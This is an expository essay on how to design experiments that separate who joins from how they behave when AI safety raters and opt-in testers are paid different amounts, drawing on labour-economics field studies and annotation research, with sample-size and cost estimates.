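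Comparing recorded traits, such as experience or earlier test results, might reveal the change. Lee recommends this check when equal shares take part in both groups, but it can miss people who differ only in unrecorded traits. The developer could avoid the problem by setting a fixed pass mark and hiring everyone who reaches it at either pay rate.

### People have several motives, and they change

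Chiong and colleagues describe one hidden trait, a taste for rewards, and include it in the error term of their first equation. But raters and testers take part for many reasons, such as money, enjoyment, competition or concern about AI.

The mix matters because two ways of recruiting can raise turnout equally but attract different people. Suppose 200 existing raters flag 40% of answers. Higher pay attracts 100 people who mostly want money and flag 30%, which lowers the average flag rate to 36.7%. An appeal about AI safety would attract 100 worried people who flag 60%, which would raise the average to 46.7%. A model that ranks people on a single scale of eagerness would predict the same newcomers in both cases, because turnout rises by the same amount.

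Dutz and colleagues met a version of this problem in the Norwegian survey. They checked several standard corrections against official records and found that some gave limits too wide to be of much use, while others excluded the true answer. A model with two hidden dimensions, one for noticing the invitation and one for finding the reward worthwhile, gave narrower and more accurate results. It needed both randomly assigned incentives and carefully timed reminders, and few rating projects have both.

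People also change after they join. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual workers as they each label 200 images in a session. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered, while passing eight of ten attention checks. The researchers selected these workers because their accuracy changed, so the examples show that such changes happen but not how common they are.

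Tiredness is one possible cause. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Their runs averaged about 1.4 to 1.5 labels at the start and 1.7 to 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, although the trend was weak for one annotator. The researchers see this as a sign of working on autopilot. A change in the material can also lengthen runs. Three equally common labels in random order produce runs that average 1.5, while a 60/20/20 split produces runs that average about 1.8. Fatigue is the more convincing explanation because agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the same batches.

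Experience can also make people stricter. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports that one annotator, who rated some images again after six months, had become more critical of errors in how the images represented people. This is only one person, but it suggests a problem with using ordinary company records. If a developer raises pay halfway through a project, the later labels come from people with more practice, so comparing labels from before and after could attribute to the raise a change that experience would have caused anyway. Paying randomly chosen groups different rates over the same period avoids this. The developer also needs to record the order of each person's labels, because a raise may lead people to work longer and label more items while tired.

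Screening removes some people before and during the work. A 2014 study of crowd workers who marked disease names in medical abstracts, *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts*, gave 346 people a qualification test. Of these, 145 passed and did some work, and the researchers later blocked only one of them. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024), a qualification test was not enough, because most workers in the open round that followed were careless and wanted to collect rewards as fast as possible. The researchers then limited access to workers who had passed most of the alertness tests hidden in that round and some who had proved reliable on earlier projects.

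With this kind of screening, a behaviour effect can turn into a selection effect. For example, a bonus during the trial round might make careless people pay attention just long enough to pass, and then they would be careless again in the main project. The ad model does not include a platform that removes people for their earlier behaviour. The best fix is to keep every label from the trial round, including those from people the developer later rejects, and compare the groups as they were before anyone was removed.

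Removing unreliable raters also changes the verdicts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used the *PluriHarms* ratings to find people who gave similar prompts very different harm scores. Dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

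Part of that difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A consistency test would still tend to remove lenient people. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily have predicted whom the test would remove.

### One rater's pay can affect another's labels

When a player chooses whether to install an app, the rewards offered to other players probably matter little, so the ad model treats each showing separately. Writing a person's judgement as Y(w) similarly assumes that each person has one judgement for each level of their own pay, w. If other people's pay matters too, the same person can have several judgements at the same w.

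Agreement bonuses break the assumption directly, because each rater's best answer depends on what the others will say. Leaderboards also break it by showing testers how strong their rivals are. Even without bonuses or leaderboards, raters may talk to each other.

Wortman Vaughan, in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, describes a project in which more than 10,000 crowd workers reported which other workers they communicated with. Many seemed to work independently, but there was a substantial network among the rest. Gray, Suri and colleagues, in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, found that workers help each other find well-paid tasks and reputable employers. But in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), a worker on the platform Toloka complained that people in its Facebook groups mostly bragged about good tasks and earnings, and another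 worker was not interested in contact with others.

Participants could distort a pay experiment just by telling each other what they were offered. Suppose turnout would be 20% if everyone received the low offer and 30% if everyone received the high one. The developer assigns the two offers at random, and people with the low offer learn that others are getting more. Some refuse out of annoyance, so turnout in their group falls to 16%, while turnout in the high-offer group stays at 30%. The measured difference is 14 points, but raising everyone's pay from the low offer to the high one would increase turnout by only 10.

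Advice about the task can have the opposite effect, making the experiment underestimate what the bonus did. Suppose a bonus leads raters to study the rules and flag 4 points more answers. They post what they learned on a forum, and raters without the bonus start flagging 2 points more. The measured difference is then only 2 points, half the true effect. Even so, this contact may well improve the labels. *Working in Pairs* (2018) cites earlier research in which workers labelled more accurately after seeing other workers' answers and arguments.

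Among opt-in testers, even the record of who found what can depend on what other testers do. Suppose two testers would each find the same failure on Friday, and the company pays only for the first report. A larger bounty leads one tester to work faster and report it on Thursday. The records then show one finding for that tester and none for the other. The company has only learned of the same failure a day sooner, but the records make it look as if the larger bounty produced an extra finding.

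Developers can limit some of the ways participants affect one another. They can keep entries private and count every independent discovery, even if only the first wins the prize. They can also randomise pay by community, so that everyone in a community gets the same offer. But with 1,000 raters in ten forums, there are only ten groups to randomise, and one unusual forum could heavily affect the results. Even using separate platforms may not keep the groups separate, because people can work on several.

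### When the reward depends on the answer

The player in the ad study received the reward for watching the ad, whether or not they installed the app. Chiong and colleagues mention another kind of ad that pays people to install, which Apple has blocked since 2011. With those ads, more installs might only mean that people wanted the payment. The reward in the study was also unrelated to the advertised app, so receiving it did not make the app more useful to the player.

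A bounty resembles the payment for installing. It links joining to the outcome, and the ad model's first equation has no term for this.

Suppose each tester would give up $100 worth of time to take part. Ana has a 5% chance of finding a failure and Ben has a 20% chance. A $1,000 bounty is worth $50 to Ana on average and $200 to Ben, so only Ben joins. A $3,000 bounty is worth $150 to Ana, so she joins too. The average success rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, although neither has changed how they work.

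If Ben's time were worth $500, the $1,000 bounty would attract neither Ana nor Ben, and the $3,000 bounty would attract both. A larger bounty can therefore bring in weaker or stronger testers, depending on what they could earn elsewhere. The arrival of stronger testers may help explain the small group of highly productive newcomers at Google. A flat fee of $150 would attract Ana whatever her chance of success, so estimates from flat fees don't reliably predict whom a bounty will recruit.

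Pay can also affect who joins by changing how hard they expect to work. Someone with a 3% chance of earning the $3,000 bounty at their usual effort would expect only $90 and would stay away. If the money would make them concentrate harder and raise their chance to 5%, they might join. The behaviour effect then helps cause the selection effect, which would be hard to represent in a model with separate equations for joining and judging.

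Some people choose their contract, for example hourly work over a bounty, as well as whether to take part. The developer then has to account for both choices. Possebom developed an economic model for this case, in which people select their own treatment and researchers see outcomes for only some of them. Randomly assigning contracts removes the choice of contract, but not the choice to take part.

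The most practical fix is to separate payment for taking part from payment for a verdict. A developer could pay every tester a flat fee and have reviewers who don't know the testers' contracts decide which reports are valid. This keeps false reports out of the outcome. If the developer also pays for findings, testers will change their behaviour partly in response to that payment, and an estimate based on flat fees won't include that response.

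### A verdict is different from an install

Even people with the same instructions may disagree about what counts as "harmful". They are much less likely to disagree about whether someone installed an app, which an app store can record.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave human annotators detailed rules for judging 392 conversations. Three annotators were not unanimous on 2.3% of conversations for hate speech, 4.3% for harassment, and 30.1% for non-violent crime, a broad category that includes copyright infringement and drug manufacturing. In a medical study, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second radiologist independently relabelled 865 possible answers to clinical questions. The two radiologists agreed on 79.4% of the "unsafe"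 labels and 59.8% of the "high-risk" ones.

Separating selection effects from behaviour effects does not require knowing the correct verdicts, because both effects are measured on the verdicts people record. But if a raise increases both turnout and the flag rate, even perfect estimates of the two effects would not show whether the newcomers flag too much or the existing raters had flagged too little.

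Some of the disagreement correlates with people's backgrounds. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites research in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and argues that a single label can reflect one group's idea of harm. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. Asked how harmful an image was to them, men averaged 0.85 and women 1.08. Asked how harmful it would be to other people, men averaged 1.24 and women 1.33. The gap fell from 0.23 to 0.09, so the same change in who takes part could have a larger or smaller selection effect depending on how the developer words the question.

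A person may also have no settled verdict for pay to change. Ghafouri and colleagues found one rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request worded differently. These cases are extreme and some may be careless clicks, but Ghafouri and colleagues say inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. For such raters, Y(w) makes more sense as the probability of a verdict than as a fixed answer. Repeating some items at the same pay would show how much each person's verdicts vary.

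More detailed rules can reduce disagreement. Berlin and Swanda use an AI system to help write long definitions, then have language models apply them. For non-violent crime, three models disagreed on 8.4% of conversations, while human annotators disagreed on 30.1%. But the researchers had refined the definitions by looking for cases where models disagreed, so the rules may suit models better than people. Models can also agree and all be wrong. And a definition that settles every difficult case changes what the labels measure, from what raters consider harmful to how well they follow the rules.

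### Where the ad model could still be used

The closest match to the ad study would be a website where people judge the same AI answers with or without pay. The company would see labels in both conditions, as the ad platform saw installs. The paid and unpaid lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did share a set of tasks, but they came from different workplaces, and nothing like an instrument determined who received a fee.

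Suppose the website offers a flat fee during randomly chosen, unannounced hours. Visitors in those hours can accept the fee or judge for free. At other times everyone judges for free. The timing of the offer is then a credible instrument for being paid, provided that the same sorts of people visit in both kinds of hour and that the offer doesn't change the labels of people who decline it.

In the unpaid hours, visitors flag 40% of answers on average. In the paid hours, 60% of visitors accept the fee and flag 41%, while the other 40% decline it and flag 46%. The average in those hours is 0.6 × 41 + 0.4 × 46 = 43%. Comparing visitors who accept the fee with those who decline it would suggest that pay makes people 5 percentage points more lenient.

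The data from the unpaid hours show the opposite. If the people who decline the fee flag a constant 46% of answers, those who accept it must flag 36% when unpaid, because 0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 46% = 40%. Payment raises their flag rate from 36% to 41%, a behaviour effect of +5 points. When nobody is paid, the people who accept the fee are also 10 points more lenient than those who decline it.

This calculation doesn't assume a copula or normal distributions. A version of the ad model could add recorded traits and estimate whether the effect differs between, say, new and experienced raters. It would still require a flat fee, little communication between raters, and answers that don't change from hour to hour. It would also cover only people who visit the site without knowing whether they will be paid, so the data would exclude anyone who would start rating only after seeing an advertised wage.

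## How could an experiment tell the two effects apart?

Most raters see the pay before deciding whether to join. To separate the two effects for these raters, a developer can randomise pay twice. It first advertises different pay to different people at random, then randomly changes what some of those who join are actually paid.

The earlier example of careful raters and reward-seekers gives these flag rates for each combination:

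| | Low realised pay | High realised pay |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined at low advertised pay | 46% | 50.8% |
| People who joined at high advertised pay | 38% | 44.4% |

Each row follows one group of people, so a difference across a row is the behaviour effect. People who joined at low pay flag 4.8 points more after a raise. Realised pay is the same for everyone in a column, so a difference down a column comes from who joined. Among people earning the high rate, those who joined at high pay flag 6.4 points less than those who joined at low pay, which is the selection effect. These are the same figures as before, but the developer no longer needs to know who is a reward-seeker.

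The 50.8% is the term E[Y(H) | D(L) = 1], which ordinary records lack. The experiment supplies it by giving a raise to people who have already accepted the low rate. This assumes that people decide whether to join based only on the advertised pay, that they stay after learning their actual pay, and that the surprise itself doesn't change their labels. It requires no copula, instrument or monotonicity assumption.

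To observe the 38%, a developer would have to promise high pay and then cut it. The developer can leave that group out, because neither effect, as defined here, uses it. But without that group, the developer can't calculate the joint part or the split in the reverse order.

### Loans that cost less than the letter promised

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, used this method with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year. In 2003 the lender mailed about 58,000 offers to former clients, each with a randomly chosen interest rate. Of these clients, 5,028 applied and 4,348 got a loan. A computer revealed the contract rate only after a loan officer had approved the application and the client had chosen the size and length of the loan. The contract rate was lower than the offered rate in 41% of cases. In the other cases, the client heard nothing about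 a possible reduction.

Interest is a cost to the client, so a high rate here corresponds to low pay for a rater. Comparing clients who accepted the same high offer but received different contract rates shows the behaviour effect. Comparing clients who accepted different offers but received the same low contract rate shows the selection effect. Nobody who accepted a low rate was then charged a high one.

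Karlan and Zinman also checked that the contract rate had stayed secret. It did not predict who applied or whom the loan officers approved, and no approved client turned down the loan. A developer could run the same check on raters. If the second pay rate predicts who joined, it must have leaked.

In the experiment's third randomization, 47% of clients learned, after completing the paperwork, that they would keep their low rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time. Their default was 13% to 21% below the average, depending on the measure. Karlan and Zinman therefore made a rough estimate that moral hazard accounts for perhaps 13% to 21% of default.

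The paper describes its evidence of moral hazard as strong and its evidence of selection as weaker, but the strong evidence comes from the reward for repaying, not from the interest rate. On the summary index of default, each extra percentage point on the monthly offered rate was associated with 0.015 standard deviations more default, and each extra point on the contract rate with 0.014. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.011. For the interest rate, selection and behaviour therefore look about equally large and equally uncertain. If raters are similar to borrowers, the promise of well-paid future work in return for good labels might change their behaviour more than a raise would.

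The choice of clients probably also limited selection, because they were all past borrowers with good repayment records and the lender had already screened out many bad risks. The lender also wrote to strangers, but 3,000 letters produced one borrower and another 5,000 produced two replies. A developer that experiments only on people who have worked for it before may likewise see less selection than it would among new applicants.

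### People also choose on the effort they expect to make

Karlan and Zinman warn that their selection effect combines two things. A high interest rate may attract both people who are riskier by nature and people who expect to make less effort to repay. Their design can't separate the two when effort responds to the terms of the loan.

A rater who responds to bonuses is more likely to join when an advertisement mentions one, just as the tester joins because a larger bounty would make them concentrate harder. The experiment would correctly show that the advertisement attracts people who take more care under a bonus. But it would be wrong to conclude that they are careful by nature, because their advantage would disappear if the developer went back to a flat wage.

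The two kinds of selection can also cancel out. A bonus might attract some people who are naturally careless and others who plan to work hard for it, leaving the average unchanged. Karlan and Zinman therefore treat a difference as evidence of selection, but don't take the lack of one to rule selection out.

### Teachers who switched contracts

A later experiment, reported in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021), filled all four cells of the table. The researchers worked with the Rwandan government to recruit primary school teachers. Some advertisements offered a performance contract that paid the best 20% of teachers an extra 100,000 Rwandan francs, about 15% of annual salary. Others offered every teacher an extra 20,000 francs. Both contracts cost the same on average, so the experiment tested the form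 of pay, not the amount.

After districts had placed the new teachers, the researchers randomly assigned each of 164 schools to one of the two contracts, so some teachers worked under a contract they had not applied for. Every recruit who stayed until the end of the year also received an 80,000-franc bonus. A teacher who had hoped to win 100,000 francs but was assigned the fixed contract therefore still received 100,000, made up of 20,000 from the contract and the 80,000 bonus. No recruit turned down the new terms.

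In the second year, working under the performance contract raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.28). Advertising the contract raised it by another 0.04 (interval −0.05 to 0.16), which gives the total of 0.20. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of a behaviour effect but little evidence either way about selection.

The selection estimate is imprecise mainly because the researchers randomised advertisements across only 18 local labour markets, each covering one district and one group of subjects. They advertised the performance contract in seven markets, the fixed one in seven and both in four. The 164 schools provided much more information about behaviour. A rating platform that randomised its advertisements by country would have the same problem, no matter how many people it hired.

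The behaviour effect also changed over time. In the first year it was only 0.06, which Leaver and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. A pay experiment that lasts one afternoon could miss changes that raters make as they learn what a contract rewards.

The performance contract attracted people with different motives. In a game where new teachers could keep a small sum or spend it on supplies for pupils, those who had applied for the performance contract gave away a share about 10 percentage points smaller. But they were at least as effective in the classroom.

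### Census workers in Malawi

Kim, Kim and Kim (2019), in *The Role of Career and Wage Incentives in Labor Productivity*, studied work closer to labelling. They offered 362 young men in Malawi jobs collecting census data. They offered 186 of them an unpaid internship with a reference and a chance of a permanent job, and the other 176 a temporary job with a wage and a performance bonus. Seventy-four people from each group joined. After training, a random half of those who joined from each group received the other group's incentive on top of their own.

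The researchers had surveyed all 362 people before making the offers, so they also had data on those who declined. They measured quality partly by the share of wrong or inconsistent entries. The internship attracted better workers, and adding a wage improved the interns' work.

Two details make those results harder to interpret. Eleven interns failed the training and none of the wage recruits did, so the internship group had lost some of its weakest members before the census began. The organisation also announced the second draw publicly, so interns who got no wage knew that others did. Some of the wage's apparent benefit could come from unpaid interns becoming discouraged. In a rater experiment, researchers should tell people their own pay but not what others receive.

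### A design for safety raters

An experiment with advertised rates of $25 and $50 an hour could run as follows:

1. Pay everyone on a list of potential raters a small fee for a short survey, before they hear about the job.
2. Offer each person either $25 or $50 an hour at random. Record who accepts, who declines and who never opens the message.
3. Train and screen everyone who accepts, with the same fixed pass mark. Keep the trial labels of people who fail.
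4. Tell a random half of those who joined at $25 that they will earn $50. Send everyone else a similar message that confirms their rate.
5. Give all the raters the same 50 AI answers in random order, including some that are clearly harmful and some that are clearly harmless.
6. Store every label with the rater's identity, offer, realised pay and place in the sequence. Record anyone who leaves after step 4.

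This produces three groups: people who joined at $25 and earn $25, people who joined at $25 and earn $50, and people who joined at $50 and earn $50. The developer finds the behaviour effect by comparing the two groups who joined at $25, and the selection effect by comparing the two groups who earn $50.

The survey and the record of offers show who stayed away. Screening has to come before the raise, or the raise could change who passes. Because the groups judge the same answers, a difference between them can't come from one group seeing worse material. The clear cases help distinguish a stricter standard from random clicking.

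### How many raters would it take?

Suppose raters flag about 45% of answers and the developer wants to detect a difference of 4 percentage points. If every label were independent, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

labels, where p is the flag rate and d is the difference. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With p = 0.45 and d = 0.04, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.0016, or about 2,425 labels per group.

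Labels from the same rater are not independent, because strict people tend to flag many answers and lenient people few. Let the correlation between two labels from one rater be 0.1. At a flag rate of 45%, this means that raters' personal flag rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. With 50 labels per rater, the required number of labels rises by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9.

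Each group then needs about 2,425 × 5.9 = 14,300 labels, which takes about 286 raters. Three groups need 858.

Recruiting more raters helps much more than collecting more labels from each one. With 200 labels per rater, each group would still need about 253 raters. Even with unlimited labels, it would need about 243, because extra labels measure each rater's strictness more precisely but don't reduce how much strictness varies between raters.

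The selection effect is harder to detect than these figures suggest, because only some of the people who join at $50 are newcomers who would have turned down $25. If 20% of people accept $25 and 30% accept $50, newcomers make up about a third of the $50 group. Their ratings would have to differ from the others' by 12 points to move the group's average by 4. In the Norwegian survey, newcomers made up about 11% of the group offered the largest incentive, so the same shift would have required a difference of 35 points. A developer who wants to measure selection would therefore do better to advertise two rates that are far apart.

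Adding people who joined at $50 but earn $25 would reveal the joint part, which was 1.6 points in the example. Detecting it takes a large sample, about 3,575 raters in each of four groups, because it means comparing two differences instead of two averages.

### When the surprise changes the work

The design treats someone who joined at $25 and now earns $50 as a person with a $50 job. But that person has also just received a raise, and gratitude might lead them to read more carefully or to go easier on the company's product.

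*When 3+1 > 4* (Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra, 2016) tested this on the freelancing site oDesk. The researchers hired people to type out the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs. One group joined at $3 an hour and earned $3. A second group joined at $3 but learned before starting that they would earn $4 because the budget was larger than expected. A third group joined at $4 and earned $4. The rater design has the same three groups.

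The workers with the surprise raise produced about 20% more than either of the other groups, whose output was the same. If output at $3 is set to 100, the two-stage method would give a behaviour effect of +20 and a selection effect of −20. The surprise is a better explanation for these figures than high pay making people work harder but attracting worse workers, and it would create two large effects that don't exist. High pay is unlikely to have attracted worse workers here, because 95% of the experienced workers invited took the job and the groups had similar work histories.

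Other evidence suggests the problem does not always arise. *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* reports that workers responded little to unexpected gifts from an employer, whether positive or negative. In Rwanda, Leaver and colleagues found no sign that switching contracts affected teachers' results, retention or job satisfaction, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

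A developer can check for a surprise effect by varying the explanation for the raise. The developer could tell half of the people who get it that it is a bonus, and the other half that $50 is the project's standard rate. Karlan and Zinman's loan officers used the second approach, presenting the lower rate as the one the computer had set. If the two groups give different labels, surprise is probably affecting the labels. Following raters for several weeks would also help, though the effect on oDesk lasted the whole four-hour job.

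Another method avoids the false expectation. Guiteras and Jack, in *Incentives, Selection, and Productivity in Labor Markets*, asked casual workers in Malawi for the lowest piece rate they would accept, then set the actual rate at random. For raters, the platform could draw an hourly rate between $20 and $60 and give the job to anyone whose stated minimum was no higher than that rate. Raters would do best to state their true minimum, because it affects whether they get the job but not the rate they are paid.

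Comparing people with the same minimum but different draws then shows the behaviour effect, while comparing people with the same draw but different minimums shows the selection effect. In Malawi, a higher piece rate increased output but didn't attract more productive workers, and men recruited at higher rates were less productive on average. The method's weakness is that people have to understand an unusual rule, and anyone who treats it as ordinary haggling will state too high a minimum.

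In a rater experiment, a surprise change in pay has to come after people have joined, because an earlier surprise can itself change who takes part. Fiore, Cheshire and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Participate in Online Research*, advertised a study to users of a dating site and revealed the true payment after people clicked but before they agreed to join. When the true payment was $60, 57.0% of those who had clicked on a $15 advertisement joined, compared with 43.4% of those who had clicked on a $60 one. The developer also has to count anyone who leaves after the surprise.

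### Raters who compare notes

If raters learn about each other's offers, that could distort the results both when they decide whether to join and after the raise. Gilchrist and colleagues invited workers directly, so nobody saw a public advertisement with a different wage. Kim and colleagues trained their two groups in separate weeks and gave everyone in the same census area the same incentives. A rating platform could send private invitations, keep the labelling period short and ask raters afterwards what they had heard about others' pay.

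If raters talk to each other a lot, randomising pay by community is safer but requires more raters. With 100 raters in each community and a correlation of just 0.02 between the average labels of people in the same community, the number of raters needed is multiplied by 1 + 99 × 0.02, or almost three. Each group would need about 850 raters, from only eight or nine communities.

### Costs and fairness

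At three minutes per answer, 50 answers take two and a half hours. The group that earns $25 an hour would cost about $17,900, and the two groups that earn $50 an hour would cost about $35,800 each. The total is roughly $89,000 before recruitment, training and platform fees. The developer would also have to contact about 3,800 people to find 858 raters, if 20% accept an offer of $25 an hour and 30% accept $50.

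Nobody in this design earns less than advertised, but the developer still withholds information. Fiore and colleagues called their design a form of deception for this reason, even though every surprise favoured the participant. An ethics board would probably want raters to agree in advance to take part in research on working conditions and to receive a full explanation at the end.

The developer could also raise everyone's pay to $50 after collecting the labels, for another $17,900. A payment made then can't affect the labels. This works only once, though, because raters who have received an unexpected top-up may expect another, and the developer will no longer know from the advertised rate what pay they thought they were accepting.

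### Adapting the design to testers

An experiment with opt-in testers yields much less data per person because most find nothing serious. If 1% of testers find a serious failure at the lower reward, detecting a rise to 2% at the higher reward requires about 2,300 testers per group, roughly as many as the whole DEF CON crowd.

One solution is to plant known weaknesses in a test version of the system and count how many each person finds. If testers find two out of ten on average, with a standard deviation of two, about 250 people per group would be enough to detect an increase of half a weakness in that average. This measures how well people search, but the planted weaknesses may be easier to find than the unknown ones that worry the developer.

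Large prizes would make it too expensive to copy the Rwandan experiment, which used a bonus to make sure that teachers who switched contracts didn't lose out. Each teacher there had a 20% chance of winning 100,000 francs, so the average incentive payment was 20,000 francs, and the bonus was 80,000, four times as much. For a tester with a 1% chance of winning $20,000, the equivalent flat payment is $200. Someone who signed up for the prize and then moved to the flat payment would need a bonus of $19,800 to be sure of not losing out.

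A cheaper design adds rewards but never takes them away. The developer pays every tester $200 and advertises an additional bounty to a random part of the list. After people have joined, it tells half of those who were offered only the $200 that they can earn the bounty too. Comparing testers who joined for the $200 alone, with and without the added bounty, shows the behaviour effect. Comparing testers who all have the bounty but joined under different advertisements shows the selection effect.

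Bounties are normally public, so a company can't post both versions on its website. It could send private invitations or run separate contests for different communities. Everyone in the same contest should have the same prize, because testers also respond to how hard their rivals are trying.

Testers also have to learn about the bounty early enough to prepare. If they learn about it only on the day of the test, they can concentrate harder but have no time to build an AI agent like CAI. The experiment would then understate the behaviour effect and count the benefits of preparation as part of the selection effect.

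Surprising volunteers with money may also put some of them off. When Fiore and colleagues used an advertisement that didn't mention payment and then offered $15, 33.9% of people who clicked went on to join. In a separate round with the same advertisement and no payment, 42.1% joined. The researchers did not assign people to these rounds at random, so other differences may explain the gap. In a tester experiment, if people leave after hearing about the money, the developer should keep them in their original group and count them as having found nothing.

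### Cheaper experiments that measure one effect

A developer with an existing panel of raters can measure the behaviour effect without advertising. It gives a raise to a random half of the panel and compares how the two halves' labels change. Lasting differences in strictness cancel out because the comparison uses each rater's own earlier labels as the baseline. With 50 labels before the raise and 50 after, and the same assumptions as above, the experiment needs about 87 raters per group instead of 286. It would need more if raters' standards drift or if raters differ greatly in how they respond to pay. The developer can give the other half the same raise later, so that nobody stays on lower pay.

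Shearer's *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* used a similar approach at a tree-planting firm. It compared daily records for the same workers under piece rates and fixed wages, and found that piece rates raised productivity by 20%. This comparison does not show what kind of people piece rates would attract to the firm.

Lazear's earlier study of Safelite partly separated the two effects without random assignment. The company moved installers to piece rates over about 18 months, so many worked under both systems. Comparing each worker with their own record showed a rise of 0.20 in log output, out of a total rise of 0.36. The working paper gives the total as 36%, and the version published in 2000 gives 44%. Most of the difference probably comes from the units, since a rise of 0.36 in log output is about 43%.

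Because Safelite chose where to change pay first, and had recently changed its management, something other than pay could have raised the same workers' output. The study does show that the relative size of the two effects can depend on what is measured. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, and virtually all of that drop came from turnover. A developer might similarly find that pay changes how carefully its existing raters read, while the average strictness of its rater pool changes mainly because of new recruits.

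The developer can measure selection alone by collecting labels before offering the work whose pay varies. It pays everyone the same fee to judge 50 answers, then offers further work at randomly chosen rates and compares the first-round labels of people who accept each rate. Nobody knew about the later offer while judging, so the rate can't have influenced those labels. The developer also has a full set of labels from each person who declines. The result covers only people willing to do the first task, so that task should be short and its fee attractive to almost everyone on the list.

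These first-round labels would also make the behaviour estimate in the full experiment more precise, since the analysis could adjust for how strict each rater was initially. The selection estimate must not include this adjustment, because if higher advertised pay attracts stricter people, adjusting for their initial strictness would remove part of the effect the developer is trying to measure. Leaver and colleagues left recruits' personal traits out of their main analysis for this reason.

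A second, higher offer to people who decline can make selection easier to detect, because it largely separates the newcomers whom higher pay attracts from people who would have joined anyway. Anyone who refuses $25 and later accepts $50 is probably a newcomer. The developer can compare the newcomers' labels with those of people who accepted $25 and were then raised to $50. If the two groups differ by 12 points, about 32 raters in each would be enough to detect the difference. Some people may accept only because a second message caught their attention, so the developer should also repeat the $25 offer to a random share of those who declined and see how many accept.
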